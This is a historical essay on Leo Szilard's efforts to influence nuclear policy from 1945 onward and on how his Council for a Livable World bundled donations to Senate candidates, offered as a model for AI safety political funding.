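# Leo Szilard's Council for a Livable World and its use as a model for AI safety politics

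## 1945 to 1961: Szilard's attempts to influence policy without votes or money

The Council for a Livable World is an American organisation that works for arms control, meaning agreements or policies that limit the testing, number or use of weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard founded it in 1962. It brings scientists' advice to Congress and recommends Senate candidates for its supporters to donate to. In 2025 and 2026 people worried about advanced AI began funding candidates in similar ways, so the Council is an obvious comparison. Szilard came to the idea at sixty-three, after some sixteen years of trying to influence policy in other ways.

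Szilard (1898–1964) grew up in Budapest, studied physics in Berlin and left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler took power. That September, while crossing a street in London, he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By 1939 he was in New York and had evidence that uranium might be the element. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt about German nuclear research and got Albert Einstein to sign it because, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. The letter led to a federal committee on uranium and eventually to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Szilard became chief physicist at its Chicago laboratory. After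 the war he moved into biology but kept returning to politics.

### The memorandum and the petition, 1945

In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt through Einstein, as he had in 1939. He wrote the President a memorandum that warned of an atomic arms race with Russia, suggested delaying the use of the bomb and asked for a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could state their views. Einstein supplied another letter of introduction, this time without knowing what the memorandum said, because secrecy rules forbade Szilard to tell him. Eleanor Roosevelt offered an appointment for 8 May, but the President died on 12 April.

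Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt, but nobody who could reach Truman. As he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), he reasoned that the Manhattan Project was so large that it must employ somebody from Kansas City, in Truman's home state, and within three days he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's secretary sent him on to James Byrnes, a private citizen whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. Byrnes listened but disagreed. General Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, had told him that Russia had no uranium. Byrnes thought Russia might be easier to manage if American military power impressed it, and he pointed out that Congress would want to see results from the two billion dollars already spent. Szilard left wishing that he had been born in America and gone into politics, and that Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics.

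Szilard's attempt failed even though he had access to Byrnes, who had real influence over the decision. Byrnes had no reason to care whether a physicist from Chicago left satisfied.

By July he no longer expected to stop the bombing, but he wanted scientists on record against it on moral grounds, so he drafted a petition to Truman for the staff of the Chicago laboratory to sign. The first version, of 3 July, asked the President to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. They included the laboratory's leading physicists and many of its biologists but hardly any chemists. The chemists told Szilard that the only question was which course would save more lives. A milder version of 17 July asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy people signed that version.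 When the laboratory's director polled 150 of its scientists, 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, with a chance to surrender before full use, and only 15 per cent chose whatever military use would end the war with the fewest Allied deaths. Unease was therefore widespread in Chicago, but many of the scientists who felt it would not have gone as far as the petition did.

Several people at the laboratory, most notably the Nobel laureate James Franck, agreed with the petition but would sign only if it went through official channels. Szilard gave in, though he suspected that officials would file it away until the war was over. He handed it to Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago project, and Compton passed it to the Army. A 1963 reconstruction, cited by the editors of Szilard's recollections, describes what followed. Groves received the petition on 25 July and held it until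 1 August, when a messenger took it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Truman was away at the Potsdam conference. Officials decided that sending it on would serve "no useful purpose", since the proper authorities had already settled the matter, and Truman never saw it.

Szilard's more modest aim, putting the petition on the public record, also took years. After Hiroshima he told the Army that he was going to declassify it and met no objection, but Groves then reconsidered. In a letter stamped "Secret", an intelligence officer told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government released the petition in 1957, and the full text first appeared in print in 1963. Szilard came to think the bombing had also deprived the scientists of the argument that might have got rid of the bomb just after the war. "We lost the moral argument", he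 told an interviewer, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill, 1945–46

The campaign for civilian control of atomic energy went very differently, and it is the one clear success of these years.

In the final weeks of the war, the War Department drafted a law to govern atomic energy in peacetime. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it. The bill would have given a new commission sole custody of fissionable materials, plants, patents and technical information. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, people who shared atomic information would have faced fines of up to $100,000 or five years in prison, and the President could in some circumstances have appointed military men to the two top posts. Atomic Archive's *The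 Manhattan Project* lists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and (with misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer among the scientists who found the bill acceptable, while many at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, objected.

Szilard might have stayed out of it if the Army had handled him better. A colonel had asked the Chicago physicists to keep quiet until the bill appeared, and promised that everyone could then testify. But the House Military Affairs Committee held a single day of hearings, on 9 October, heard only supporters and closed the matter. The same day, Compton told the Chicago staff that the department had wanted silence because it hoped to get the law passed without "unnecessary discussions" in Congress. Szilard got up and said that no such bill would pass without discussion if he could help it.

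He gave the story to two Chicago newspapers, one of which put it on the front page, and went to Washington with Edward Condon, a physicist then at Westinghouse. Their best move was to consult Robert Lamb, who advised the CIO union federation on legislation. Lamb read the bill, agreed that it must not pass and sent them to two congressmen, one of whom sat on May's committee. Many people in Washington wanted to meet someone who understood the bomb, and by Szilard's account he and Condon made cabinet members wait one day for an appointment, senators two and congressmen three. Meanwhile the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge organised themselves and talked to the press, and Time's *The Atomic Age* described a committee "flooded with scientists' protests". May gave way and reopened the hearings for one more day, 18 October. Szilard had one night's notice and wrote his testimony that night. May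 remarked drily that he had taken up two and a half hours of the committee's time.

Accounts differ on how the bill failed. According to Szilard, it was held up in the House Rules Committee and never reached the floor. According to the National WWII Museum, it passed the House easily and stalled in the Senate. Szilard's version seems more likely, since a House committee was still taking testimony in the second half of October, and the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that congressional support for the Army's bill had collapsed by the end of the year. Truman dropped it. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, chaired a new Senate committee, which spent November and December learning some physics with Condon as its adviser. McMahon introduced a rival bill that put atomic energy under five civilian commissioners. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946, the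 House followed on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

This worked where the petition had failed partly because there was a bill, with clauses that a critic could read out and a legislator could vote against. The committee was about to send it to the House, and that deadline forced the scientists to act within days and gave the newspapers a story. The scientists also went in person, at a time when almost nobody else in Washington could explain the subject. All this probably mattered more because the bill had little support outside the War Department. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, complained that the department had left him a copy for half a day and taken it back. The Navy had no particular view. James Newman, an official in the office meant to steer the bill through Congress, told Szilard that he disliked it too. According to Wellerstein, McMahon saw a chance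 to make a name for himself. The scientists had no votes or money of their own, but some of their allies plainly did have votes, since groups with large memberships joined in, among them the League of Women Voters and the Farm Bureau. At the start, the scientists were also only trying to stop a bill, which is much easier in Congress than getting one passed.

Szilard played a large part early on and a small one later. He raised the alarm, made introductions and testified before House and Senate committees. He said he could have gone home by early 1946, because more influential people had taken over.

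The victory had limits. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* records that last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, close to what the scientists had originally opposed. The new civilian commission kept almost the whole stockpile under Truman, but the military gained custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward. The experts Washington trusted were also wrong about how soon Russia could build a bomb, the question that mattered most for an arms race. Szilard and the younger physicists argued hard that Russia would need no more than five years, but Byrnes asked around and settled on seven to fifteen. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

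### Educating the public: the Emergency Committee and the *Bulletin*

With domestic control settled, the scientists' larger aim was international control, but they had no bill to fight over there. In May 1946 Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to raise money for public education, with Einstein as chairman and Szilard as one of eight trustees. The Committee aimed to collect a million dollars from private donors for groups already doing this work, including the Federation of American Scientists. Its members also toured giving lectures. The Committee argued that no defence against atomic bombs existed, that other countries would build their own, and that only international control and eventually the abolition of war could solve the problem.

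Fundraising went well at first, but the Committee's campaign was meant to help the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, which failed when the Soviet Union refused it. By the end of 1948 the Committee had concluded that educating mankind about atomic energy was a long-range task "which cannot be solved on an emergency basis", and it formally dissolved in October 1951. Szilard suggested giving the remaining money to the Quakers, but the trustees gave it to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Szilard had thus helped to run an organisation that raised money on scientists' prestige sixteen years before the Council, but it spent the money on pamphlets, films and lectures, which a senator could ignore without consequence.

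Szilard wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* but did not found it. Former Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago started it in 1945, prominently the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson, and Rabinowitch edited it until he died in 1973. Szilard used it to put arguments to other scientists and the readers who followed them. It also supported him on a technical point. In 1950 he said on a radio programme that a large enough hydrogen bomb, rigged with common materials to spread radioactivity, might wipe out mankind. A former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission attacked the speakers, and *Time* compared Szilard to Chicken Little. The *Bulletin* commissioned a study, which found the weapon feasible. The *Bulletin* was less effective at influencing policy, and Einstein complained in 1951 that it had become "no more than a publication of neutral information".

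Szilard (1953) explained the loss of momentum in notes he dictated that October. For a short time after the war, scientists had left their laboratories, travelled to Washington, given press conferences and been on the radio. "No scientist can keep up this activity for long and remain a scientist," he said, and so they had gradually fallen silent.

### Talking to the Soviet side

In the later 1950s Szilard put much of his effort into private talks with Soviet scientists, mainly at the Pugwash meetings between scientists from East and West. Here too he was a participant and not a founder. Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the meetings in 1957, two years after a manifesto by Russell and Einstein had called for them. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first, in his birthplace of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Szilard also tried to arrange his own meeting of top Russian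 and American scientists. Foster (1960), then a vice president of the chemical company Olin Mathieson, wrote to him about the plan that September, when Szilard was a patient in a New York hospital.

The following month Szilard met Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in New York. Khrushchev's staff had allotted fifteen minutes, but they talked for two hours. According to *Are We on the Road to War?* (1962), Szilard began by saying that whether Kennedy or Nixon won the presidential election, the next government would try to reach an understanding with Russia on stopping the arms race, and Khrushchev answered in all seriousness that he believed so too. This is Szilard's own account, from a speech to American students. It is good evidence that Khrushchev would listen to him, but it mentions no commitment on either side and is not much evidence of anything further.

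In November he left the hospital, took a taxi to the airport and flew to Moscow for the sixth Pugwash conference. He stayed about a month after it ended because he believed that only in private conversation could he get anything across to his Russian colleagues or learn what they really thought. Over tea, a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences told him that disarmament would let the country end its housing shortage and build twenty dams in Africa instead of one. Szilard noticed that none of the Russians brought up a ban on bomb tests, which some of them had cared about passionately two years before. He asked them to be patient with Kennedy, who would need six months or more to get organised.

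Washington had little interest in this useful intelligence. When Szilard returned in February 1961, his friends there were preparing a test-ban offer and hoped to hear that Moscow would probably accept it. He doubted that it would. In April the United States backed the failed invasion of Cuba, which surprised him. He thought a successful invasion would have blocked any arms control agreement for many years.

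### The diagnosis of 1961

Szilard stayed on in Washington to see how decisions got made. He thought the new men in Kennedy's administration understood the danger but were too busy keeping the worst from happening day to day to agree on a long-term approach. Congress troubled him more. Several members, particularly senators, gave him a lucid analysis in private and then added, "Of course, I could not say this in public."

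That autumn he received an honorary degree from Brandeis University and told its trustees over dinner that the country was in very serious trouble. They asked what they could do about it. He had no answer, and began looking for one when he got back to Washington. He first considered a lobby that would bring scholars and scientists to the capital to talk sense to officials and key members of Congress, which was more or less what he had been doing since 1945. But he came to think that such people "would be heard, but that they might not be listened to" if they could not deliver votes. In a later memorandum for the Council, Szilard added campaign contributions as an alternative to votes.

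Szilard based this diagnosis mostly on his own conversations, and a senator who agreed with him in private may only have been polite, or may have agreed about the danger but not the remedy. The diagnosis also doesn't fit what happened in 1945, when scientists without votes or money helped defeat a bill the President had endorsed. But those scientists had a bad bill to stop, a deadline for stopping it, and the novelty of being physicists in Washington. Supporters of arms control had none of these advantages in 1961. A senator who spoke up for an agreement with Moscow also took a political risk at home, which a scientist's good argument did not reduce.

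Szilard presented this reasoning at Harvard, where, by the Council for a Livable World's account, students and faculty packed a lecture hall on 17 November 1961 to hear him. He now had an answer to the question the Brandeis trustees had asked.

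## 1961 to 1964: how the Council was designed and what its first donations did

Szilard called the Harvard talk "Are We on the Road to War?" He gave it at nine colleges between November 1961 and February 1962, revising it as he went, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the final text that April. He told the students that the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were slim, because America and Russia each kept reacting to the other's last move. He argued that Americans could not influence the Soviet government directly, but they might change their own government's attitude, which might in turn change the Soviet government's. He thought a dedicated minority could do this if its members agreed on what to ask for.

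Szilard blamed much of the trouble between America and Russia on national bias. In Berlin after the First World War, his friend Michael Polanyi had suggested that people should be one per cent more generous to others than others are to them. Szilard replied that when two people treat each other equally well, each believes he is being 30 per cent more generous, so the figure would have to be 31 per cent. He thought the bias between America and Russia was much larger.

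An arms control agreement did not seem near, so the speech was mostly about steps that America could take alone. The most important step concerned a first strike. According to press reports, a growing school of thought in the Defense Department held that in a war with Russia the United States should bomb Russian rocket and air bases but spare the cities. On this view, Russia would negotiate because it would have lost perhaps 90 per cent of its striking force and would still have its cities to lose. At Berkeley in January, Szilard called this "counterforce strategy" and argued that it had to mean a first strike. Russia would not wait while America destroyed its bases one at a time, so the attack would have to be sudden and hit every known base at once. He argued that even pretending to have such a plan would push Russia into an all-out arms race. He wanted supporters to oppose both the plan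 and the threat, and thought they could win because some officials already had doubts.

He also wanted America to declare that it would not bomb Russian cities or bases unless someone had bombed American ones first, or bombed an ally without provocation. Szilard would still have let American forces use atomic weapons first against troops in combat, but only on their own side of the prewar border. He thought a country losing a war would find this limited promise easier to keep than a total ban on first use, so other countries would be more likely to believe it.

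In the rest of the list, Szilard proposed that American bombs in Europe stay under American command and that Germany not make its own. He wanted the government to stop winning "meaningless battles in the cold war". His example was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he thought had no function at the time. America had used its votes there to install a Swedish director whom the Russians opposed. He also wanted private groups to work on birth control and on forms of democracy that would suit Southeast Asia and Africa. He dismissed bomb tests and fallout shelters as "more the symptoms of the trouble we are in than the cause".

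A president would decide most of the military items. Senators could press him on them but would not vote on matters such as whether the Air Force planned a first strike.

### From the pledge to the briefing

The scheme began with the two percent pledge, which in the speech was a promise to spend that share of income on campaign contributions every year. By 1963 the money could also go to the Council's own work. People on high incomes could give 3 per cent of their after-tax income instead. Anyone who found 2 per cent too much could give 1 per cent, or $100 a year, and still get the Council's advice. Members also promised to vote in primaries and elections, and to vote solely on war and peace in federal contests.

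Next, a council of scientists and its political advisers would decide what to ask for. They would hold hearings about every four months and separate the goals that still needed research from those that political action could already achieve. Members would pick at least one of the published goals to support. The Washington office would then tell each member which elections mattered for that goal, and might send different members to different elections. At Berkeley, Szilard said the office need not endorse anybody, since members could look at an election and work out which candidate to prefer, but by the autumn of 1962 the Council was recommending candidates outright.

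The member then made out a cheque to the candidate but posted it to the Council, which forwarded it with the others. Szilard wanted the cheques bundled in this way so that the Council could keep track of the money and have better contact with the people who received it. According to a draft brochure from about 1968, kept with Szilard's memoranda, bundling also had a legal advantage. Federal law barred any person or organisation from giving a candidate more than $5,000. That limit would have applied to the Council if it had pooled the donations and given them in its own name, but a hundred supporters writing cheques for $200 could send $20,000.

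The last part of the plan was for scientists to visit Washington and speak in what Szilard liked to call "the sweet voice of reason". The donations were meant only to get them a hearing. Szilard warned the students that people in Washington wanted to be convinced and "do not want to be bribed or blackmailed". In his view, someone who gave steadily to key members of Congress could count on them to listen "as long as he talks sense".

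Szilard's plan gradually stopped relying on votes. In the text of Christmas 1961, the minority might command ten per cent of the vote, and in the printed version "a few per cent". By the time of his 1963 memorandum, Szilard was counting on reason and contributions together. The change made sense because a few thousand supporters scattered around university towns could hardly swing an election with their own votes, but they could send cheques to any state.

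The Council's briefings started early. According to the draft brochure, a Council memorandum of 1963 and a conference that June on what disarmament would do to the economy were largely responsible for Senate hearings on the subject later that year. This is the Council's own account of its influence, but labour and industry had been reluctant to face the subject, so an outside group may well have been needed to raise it.

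### Who would run it

On 28 February 1962 Szilard sent colleagues a plan headed "The Next Step". Szilard (1962) proposed to start with about thirty scientists as Associates, roughly a third of them from Stanford. They would meet once a year, talk to politicians when they were in Washington anyway, and look for good candidates in their home towns. A smaller group of Fellows, chosen from the Associates and numbering eleven on his draft list, would elect a board of five to seven directors and a panel of political advisers. The board and the panel would meet six to ten times a year, for several days at a time. Szilard compared the Fellows to the shareholders of a company, who choose the directors but do not run the business.

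Szilard's plan, drawn up before the organisation existed, dealt with the problem he had described in 1953, that scientists could not keep up political work and remain scientists. He thought it essential that the Fellows be at the peak of their research, so he kept their duties to about three meetings a year and expected the Associates to take turns. The advisers were to supply the knowledge of Washington that the scientists lacked. He had in mind people such as the publisher of the *New Republic* and two Harvard law professors. Two Senate aides he wanted were interested but not free to serve.

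Szilard admitted that he could not ask anyone to serve without saying who else had agreed, so he wrote to everyone at once. On 3 March 1962, he asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to become an Associate and a Fellow, and hoped he would not rule out joining the board (Szilard, 1962). The Council for a Livable World (2022) dates its founding meeting to 2 June 1962.

Only four of the resulting board's eleven members were scientists: Szilard, the Yale chemist William Doering, the physicist Bernard Feld and the biologist Maurice Fox. Szilard and Doering were co-chairs. The others included the theatre director Arthur Penn, the president of the National Farmers Union, a political scientist and a lawyer. Ruth Adams of the *Bulletin*, another member, later asked Szilard how he had chosen the group, and he replied, "Your sense of humor" (Lanouette and Grufman, 2012, *Leo Szilard and the Founding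 of Council for a Livable World*).

### Why the Senate

Lanouette and Grufman, whose history appears on the Council's website, describe the choice to support Senate candidates as a cost-benefit calculation. Szilard hoped for treaties with the Soviet Union, and the Senate votes on treaties. Each state elects two senators, so a senator from South Dakota has the same vote as one from New York, and campaigns in thinly populated western states are much cheaper. Senators also serve six years, so supporters don't have to fund a campaign every two years, as they would for a House member.

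According to the draft brochure, a Senate campaign cost $1 million to $2.5 million, but only around $300,000 in a small state. A gift of $20,000 would have covered about 7 per cent of a small-state campaign and at most 2 per cent of a large one.

It isn't clear how much of this Szilard had worked out in 1961. The speech refers to "seats in Congress" and doesn't mention small states, and in 1963 he was still writing about "Congressional candidates". Lanouette and Grufman also say he hoped for a test-ban treaty first, though he had told the students that tests were a peripheral issue. In the 1963 memorandum, however, he wrote that it was easier to go on building rockets than to reach an agreement that the Senate might ratify. He probably developed the full argument gradually, as he went from speaking to students to choosing candidates.

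The strategy was weaker for treaties, which need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Winning inexpensive races in the West could add a handful of votes, which would matter only when the count was close. The first treaty to reach the Senate after the Council's founding, the partial ban on nuclear tests, passed in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, and would have passed without anyone the Council had helped. A sympathetic senator could still be useful in other ways, for instance by publicly stating views that his colleagues would voice only in private.

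### The sums

In the 1963 memorandum Szilard imagined 20,000 people with an average income of $10,000, who would give $2 million a year at 1 per cent of income or $4 million at 2 per cent. The table compares his earlier, much larger figures with what he had by February 1962. Where he gave no total, the figure is based on an income of $10,000 and a donation of the full 2 per cent.

| | Supporters | Gift per person | Total per year |
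|---|---|---|---|
| Speech at Berkeley, January 1962: long-term hope | 200,000 | $100 | $20 million |
| Printed speech, April 1962: long-term hope | 150,000 | $133 | $20 million |
| Target before starting political work, February 1962 | 25,000 | $200 | $5 million |
| Memorandum, 1963 | 20,000 | $100–200 | $2–4 million |
| Firm pledges, February 1962 | about 400 | $200 | $80,000 |

Ruth Adams had estimated the 400 firm pledges by going through Szilard's post. By then a Harvard graduate student had mailed more than 11,000 copies of the speech and another 2,500 had gone out from Chicago, which works out to roughly one pledge for every 35 copies. Szilard was pleased with the response, and at the University of Oregon, where he had expected little, 1,200 people turned up at three in the afternoon. But he expected to get only 1,000 or 2,000 pledges if he just waited. To reach 25,000, he thought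 he would have to spend about $2 on each, or $50,000, which he hoped to raise from the people who had already pledged or at dinners costing $300 a plate.

Szilard never came close to that target, but the Council began its political work that summer anyway. In 1963 he predicted that it could become the most effective public-interest lobby in Washington once it had 10,000 supporters.

In the 1962 election the Council forwarded more than $34,000, less than half of what even 400 people would have given at the rate in the table. Some pledgers probably earned much less than $10,000, since Szilard had been speaking mainly to students, and some of the money they gave may have gone to running the Council.

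Lanouette and Grufman write that Szilard had first hoped for $25 million, but this does not fit his papers. Raising that much at $200 each would have taken 125,000 supporters. The closest figure in the speech is $20 million, which he expected only after the movement had grown far beyond its first target. Lanouette and Grufman may have conflated that figure with the 25,000 pledges, although Szilard could have used a bigger number in conversation.

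### McGovern and two others

The Council recommended three Senate candidates in 1962, and all three won. One was George McGovern, a former congressman who had run Kennedy's Food for Peace programme and was standing in South Dakota. By Szilard's account, the Council sent McGovern over $20,000 and the other two over $10,000 and over $4,000 respectively.

Szilard left the other two unnamed. One was almost certainly Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania. Holmes Alexander, a hostile *Boston Herald* columnist who had talked to the Council's executive director, named McGovern and Clark as its two Democrats of 1962. Szilard's files hold the column together with letters from supporters such as Kotcher (1964). The draft brochure lists six senators for 1962: McGovern, Clark, Frank Church of Idaho, William Fulbright of Arkansas, Jacob Javits of New York and Wayne Morse of Oregon. However, the Council may later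 have counted people to whom it had given only minor help. The third candidate may have been Church, who fits the small-state argument best, but this is a guess. Clark does not fit that argument, since Pennsylvania was one of the largest states.

McGovern narrowly won a race in which about a quarter of a million people voted. The first complete canvass put him about 500 votes ahead, and his Republican opponent, Joe Bottum, conceded only on 5 December, according to Realtime1960s' *Election of George McGovern to Senate is Confirmed*. Fox News' *S.D. Candidates May Face Recount* (2004) reports a margin of 597 votes after a statewide recount. Szilard noted that McGovern was the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in South Dakota in 26 years.

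The Council's money may well have won McGovern the election. A supporter in the San Francisco area wrote to Szilard in March 1964 that the senator, on a recent visit, had given the Council credit for his win. That account is second-hand, and McGovern had good reason to share credit with his donors. The numbers are better evidence. If the money brought him 598 votes, about one in every two hundred he received, he would have lost without it. That is quite believable for a gift that may have paid for 7 per cent of his campaign or more. It would be more certain if there were a record of what the campaign bought with the $20,000, and of whether other donors would have made up the difference.

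The Council was probably right that McGovern would have lost without its money. But with a margin of 597 votes, the same is true of almost everything else that helped him. He had spent years rebuilding the state's Democratic party. Bottum had been appointed to the seat only earlier that year, after the sitting senator died, so McGovern did not have to beat an established incumbent. The result is also a poor guide to what $20,000 would do elsewhere, since it would not have changed the outcome of a race decided by five points. Szilard and his colleagues showed good judgement in picking a state where campaigning was cheap and a candidate who needed the money, but they were also lucky that he won such a close race.

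### Early money, and the trouble it caused

In the autumn of 1963 the Council asked supporters to give to three Democratic senators who would face re-election a year later: Quentin Burdick of North Dakota, Frank Moss of Utah and Gale McGee of Wyoming. All three came from small western states, so this list matched the Senate argument much better than the 1962 list had. Szilard put the total at $30,000 and wrote that the money would give the three senators an early start. By February 1964 Burdick had received about $13,000 and the other two about $7,000 each, and about $3,000 had gone to other senators.

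Early money goes further in a campaign, and it also lets a senator get used to having it. Lanouette and Grufman report that when the larger sums failed to appear, Szilard quipped that nowhere near as much was needed, because threatening to withhold donations works as well on congressmen as promising to make them. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told the students about blackmail. The quip plausibly describes how donors get influence, but only over a senator who already expects the money and would miss it. In 1962 the Council had nobody in that position except perhaps McGovern, though it had a few more after the gifts of 1963.

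The Council bundled donations so that a senator would know which group his money came from, but his opponents could find out too. In March 1964 Alexander wrote that the Senate now contained a nucleus of men "beholden to a group that favors disarmament in the face of the enemy". A second column compared the Council to the John Birch Society, a far-right group that McGee said was attacking him in Wyoming. Alexander also drew on a paper that Szilard gave at a Pugwash meeting in 1961. The paper proposed a million-dollar reward for Americans who reported violations of a disarmament treaty, and an international court that could sentence offenders to death and authorise any American to carry out the sentence. Alexander asked McGee to repudiate Szilard and the Council, and McGee refused.

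H. Ashton Crosby, the Council's executive director, sent Szilard the clippings on 10 March. He wrote that he was worried about what the articles "may do to our Senators", not about the Council, and he was trying to get someone senior in the administration to vouch for it. Szilard died on 30 May, five months before McGee, Moss and Burdick stood for re-election.

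## 1964 to 2026: the Council's record after Szilard

Alexander's columns did little harm. The Council's office saw hardly any response to them that spring, and McGee, Moss and Burdick all won re-election in November. Lyndon Johnson's landslide presidential win made it an easy year for Democrats. All nine candidates on the Council's Senate list were Democrats, and all won. In 1966, a harder year for the party, seven of the Council's ten candidates won, including three Republicans. These figures come from a 1968 leaflet in Szilard's papers.

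William Doering and Bernard Feld, two of the scientists on the first board, led the Council after Szilard. In August 1968 Doering sent an angry telegram to Hubert Humphrey's presidential campaign, which had used his name without permission. He wrote that the Council had about 8,000 regular supporters and had raised over $250,000 for that year's candidates. The telegram is preserved with the Council's *Washington Bulletin* (1973). Szilard had wanted 10,000 supporters giving at least $100 a year each. The Council was close to that number, but its supporters had given candidates only about $30 each. In 1973 it wrote to people who had given to McGovern's presidential campaign, and its supporters more than doubled.

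The Council attached no conditions to its money, and some senators it funded took positions it opposed. McGee, for example, supported the Vietnam War. In a draft of the Council's 1968 brochure, someone typed "The traitor" in brackets after his name.

### Missile defence, 1969

By 1968 the Council had held more than thirty private seminars for senators and their staff, in groups small enough for each senator to join in. Vietnam took up much of the programme, but the Council also gave priority to anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. A draft memorandum from Szilard's last months had already set out the main objection to ABMs. If Russia defended its cities, America would build more missiles to get through, Russia would build more in reply, and America would want a defence of its own.

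In 1969 President Nixon asked Congress to pay for Safeguard, an ABM system to protect American missile bases. The Council published a 36-page critique by its vice-president, Allan Forbes. Herbert York, a physicist who had once run the Pentagon's research, tutored the two senators who led the opposition, John Cooper of Kentucky and Philip Hart of Michigan. Senate aides arranged more small-group briefings.

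Outside scientists were useful partly because a senator who heard only from the Pentagon would not have known if officials misreported what their own advisers had told them. *Invoking the Experts*, a book chapter on the debate, describes how the Pentagon's head of research cited a panel of scientists in support of Safeguard. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, objected that it had not made the recommendations attributed to it.

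On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on stopping Safeguard, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie in the system's favour. Powerbase's *Political Warfare Timeline 1969* calls this the closest vote on a major defence programme since 1941. McGovern voted against Safeguard, so if the Council's money won him his Senate seat in 1962, it also produced the tie.

The effect of the Council's briefings is harder to judge. In a tribute to York on the Council's website, someone who had lobbied against Safeguard credits York, his colleagues and the Senate aides, and does not mention the Council's part. The Council had helped Hart in 1964, but Cooper, who was not among the senators it had helped up to 1966, listened to York just as closely. The Council was probably a useful part of a larger campaign in which the scientists' knowledge mattered more than the donations.

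The opponents also lost the vote. The Council later argued that the ABM never recovered from it, and the argument has some merit. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting such systems on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of talks, and the Army retired Safeguard in 1976 (Lang 2017, *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*). But Safeguard's supporters concluded that Moscow agreed to limits because Washington had a system to trade away.

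### New rules for donations

In July 1973 the Senate passed a campaign finance bill that would have stopped most political committees from spending more than $3,000 on behalf of any one candidate. Supporters of the Council for a Livable World made out their cheques to the candidates, so their donations would not have counted towards the Council's limit. But the cost of writing to supporters about a candidate might have counted towards it, and also towards a ceiling on the candidate's own spending. The Council feared that groups like it would become insignificant, while the dairy industry and the unions would get round the limit by setting up many committees.

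The law Congress passed in 1974 was more favorable to the Council. It let an individual give a candidate up to $1,000 per election and an established PAC give up to $5,000. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court kept these caps but struck down the limits on spending. Under federal rules, a gift that a donor earmarks for a candidate and sends through a group counts against the donor's cap. It also counts against the group's cap, but only if the group controls who gets the money. The group must report the donor and the recipient, and forward the money within ten days.

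The caps made bundling more valuable, because a rich donor could no longer write one large cheque to a candidate. Business adapted too, by forming PACs. In a letter of March 1976, also in Szilard's papers, Doering reported that 242 new PACs had registered the year before, 176 of them for business interests. Doering also asked supporters with surnames from A to K to write a cheque to William Green, who ran unsuccessfully for the Senate in Pennsylvania, and everyone else to write one to the Council.

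Two court decisions in 2010 changed the system again. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court let corporations and unions spend as much as they liked on elections, provided they did not coordinate with candidates. An appeals court then ruled that groups that only spend independently may accept donations of any size. This led to super PACs, through which one wealthy donor can now spend more than everyone on the Council's mailing list combined.

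Szilard's method is still legal. In the 2026 elections, a supporter could give a candidate $3,500 each for the primary and the general election. A group like the Council may recommend candidates, and its PAC may forward supporters' donations and add up to $5,000 of its own per election. As a 501(c)(4), the group may lobby without limit, and it could pay for its own advertisements or set up a super PAC. An affiliated charity may do research but may not endorse candidates. The Council has had such an affiliate, now called the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, since 1980.

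### The money today

The Council now backs House candidates as well, partly through a committee called PeacePAC. Candidates who want its endorsement fill in a questionnaire on nuclear weapons, defence spending and current wars. The Council reports that it raised $2.1 million for candidates in 2012, nearly $1.2 million in 2018 (*It's our birthday! 30 facts you might not know about the Council*, 2020) and $1.5 million for the 2020 elections. Allowing for inflation, it raised at least as much in 1968 as in 2020.

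| Election | Raised for candidates | In 2020 prices, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $34,000 | $290,000 |
| 1968 (to August) | $250,000 | $1.9 million |
| 2012 | $2.1 million | $2.4 million |
| 2018 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2020 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

Campaigns became far more expensive. In 1972, all Senate candidates together spent about $31 million, while in 2020 several raised more than $100 million each. The Council's money therefore pays for a much smaller share of a campaign than it did when $20,000 went to South Dakota.

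The organisation is tiny. Its income was about $328,000 in 2024, and it spent slightly more. More than 60,000 people receive its emails or letters, but membership costs $5 a year, far less than the two percent pledge.

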